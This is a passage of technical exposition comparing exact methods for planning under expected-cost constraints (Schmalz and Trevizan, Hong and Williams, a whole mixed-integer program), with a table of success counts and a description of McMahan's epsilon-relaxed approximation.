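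Schmalz and Trevizan compared three exact methods on planning problems with limits on expected costs. The first solves a mixed-integer program for the whole model, and the second is Hong and Williams's method. The third, Schmalz and Trevizan's own, starts with a small part of the model and adds states only when a promising policy would visit them. The table shows how many of each method's 30 attempts succeeded within 30 minutes. For the third method, it shows results for the version without $M$.

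| Problem | Whole program | Hong and Williams | Schmalz and Trevizan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small building with two lifts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Printer, limits that don't matter | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Printer, strict limits | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Largest road network with flat tyres | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Hong and Williams's method performed best when the unconstrained optimum satisfied the limits, because the method tries that policy first. It performed poorly when few of the policies that scored well under the multipliers were permitted. On one small problem with no permitted policy, it listed 3,000 policies in half an hour without reaching an answer, while Schmalz and Trevizan's method detected within a second that the problem had no solution.

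When exact methods are too slow, slightly relaxing the rule can provide another upper bound. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time method for finding a policy whose value is at least the best permitted value, but which may exceed the limit by a small amount $\epsilon$. The method covers limits on both expected cost and the probability of an event. The resulting policy's value can be used to bound the loss of any permitted policy of the same class. This bound can also be loose, because a small change in the threshold can make the best value of a deterministic policy jump, as happens on the grid between 0.20 and 0.21.
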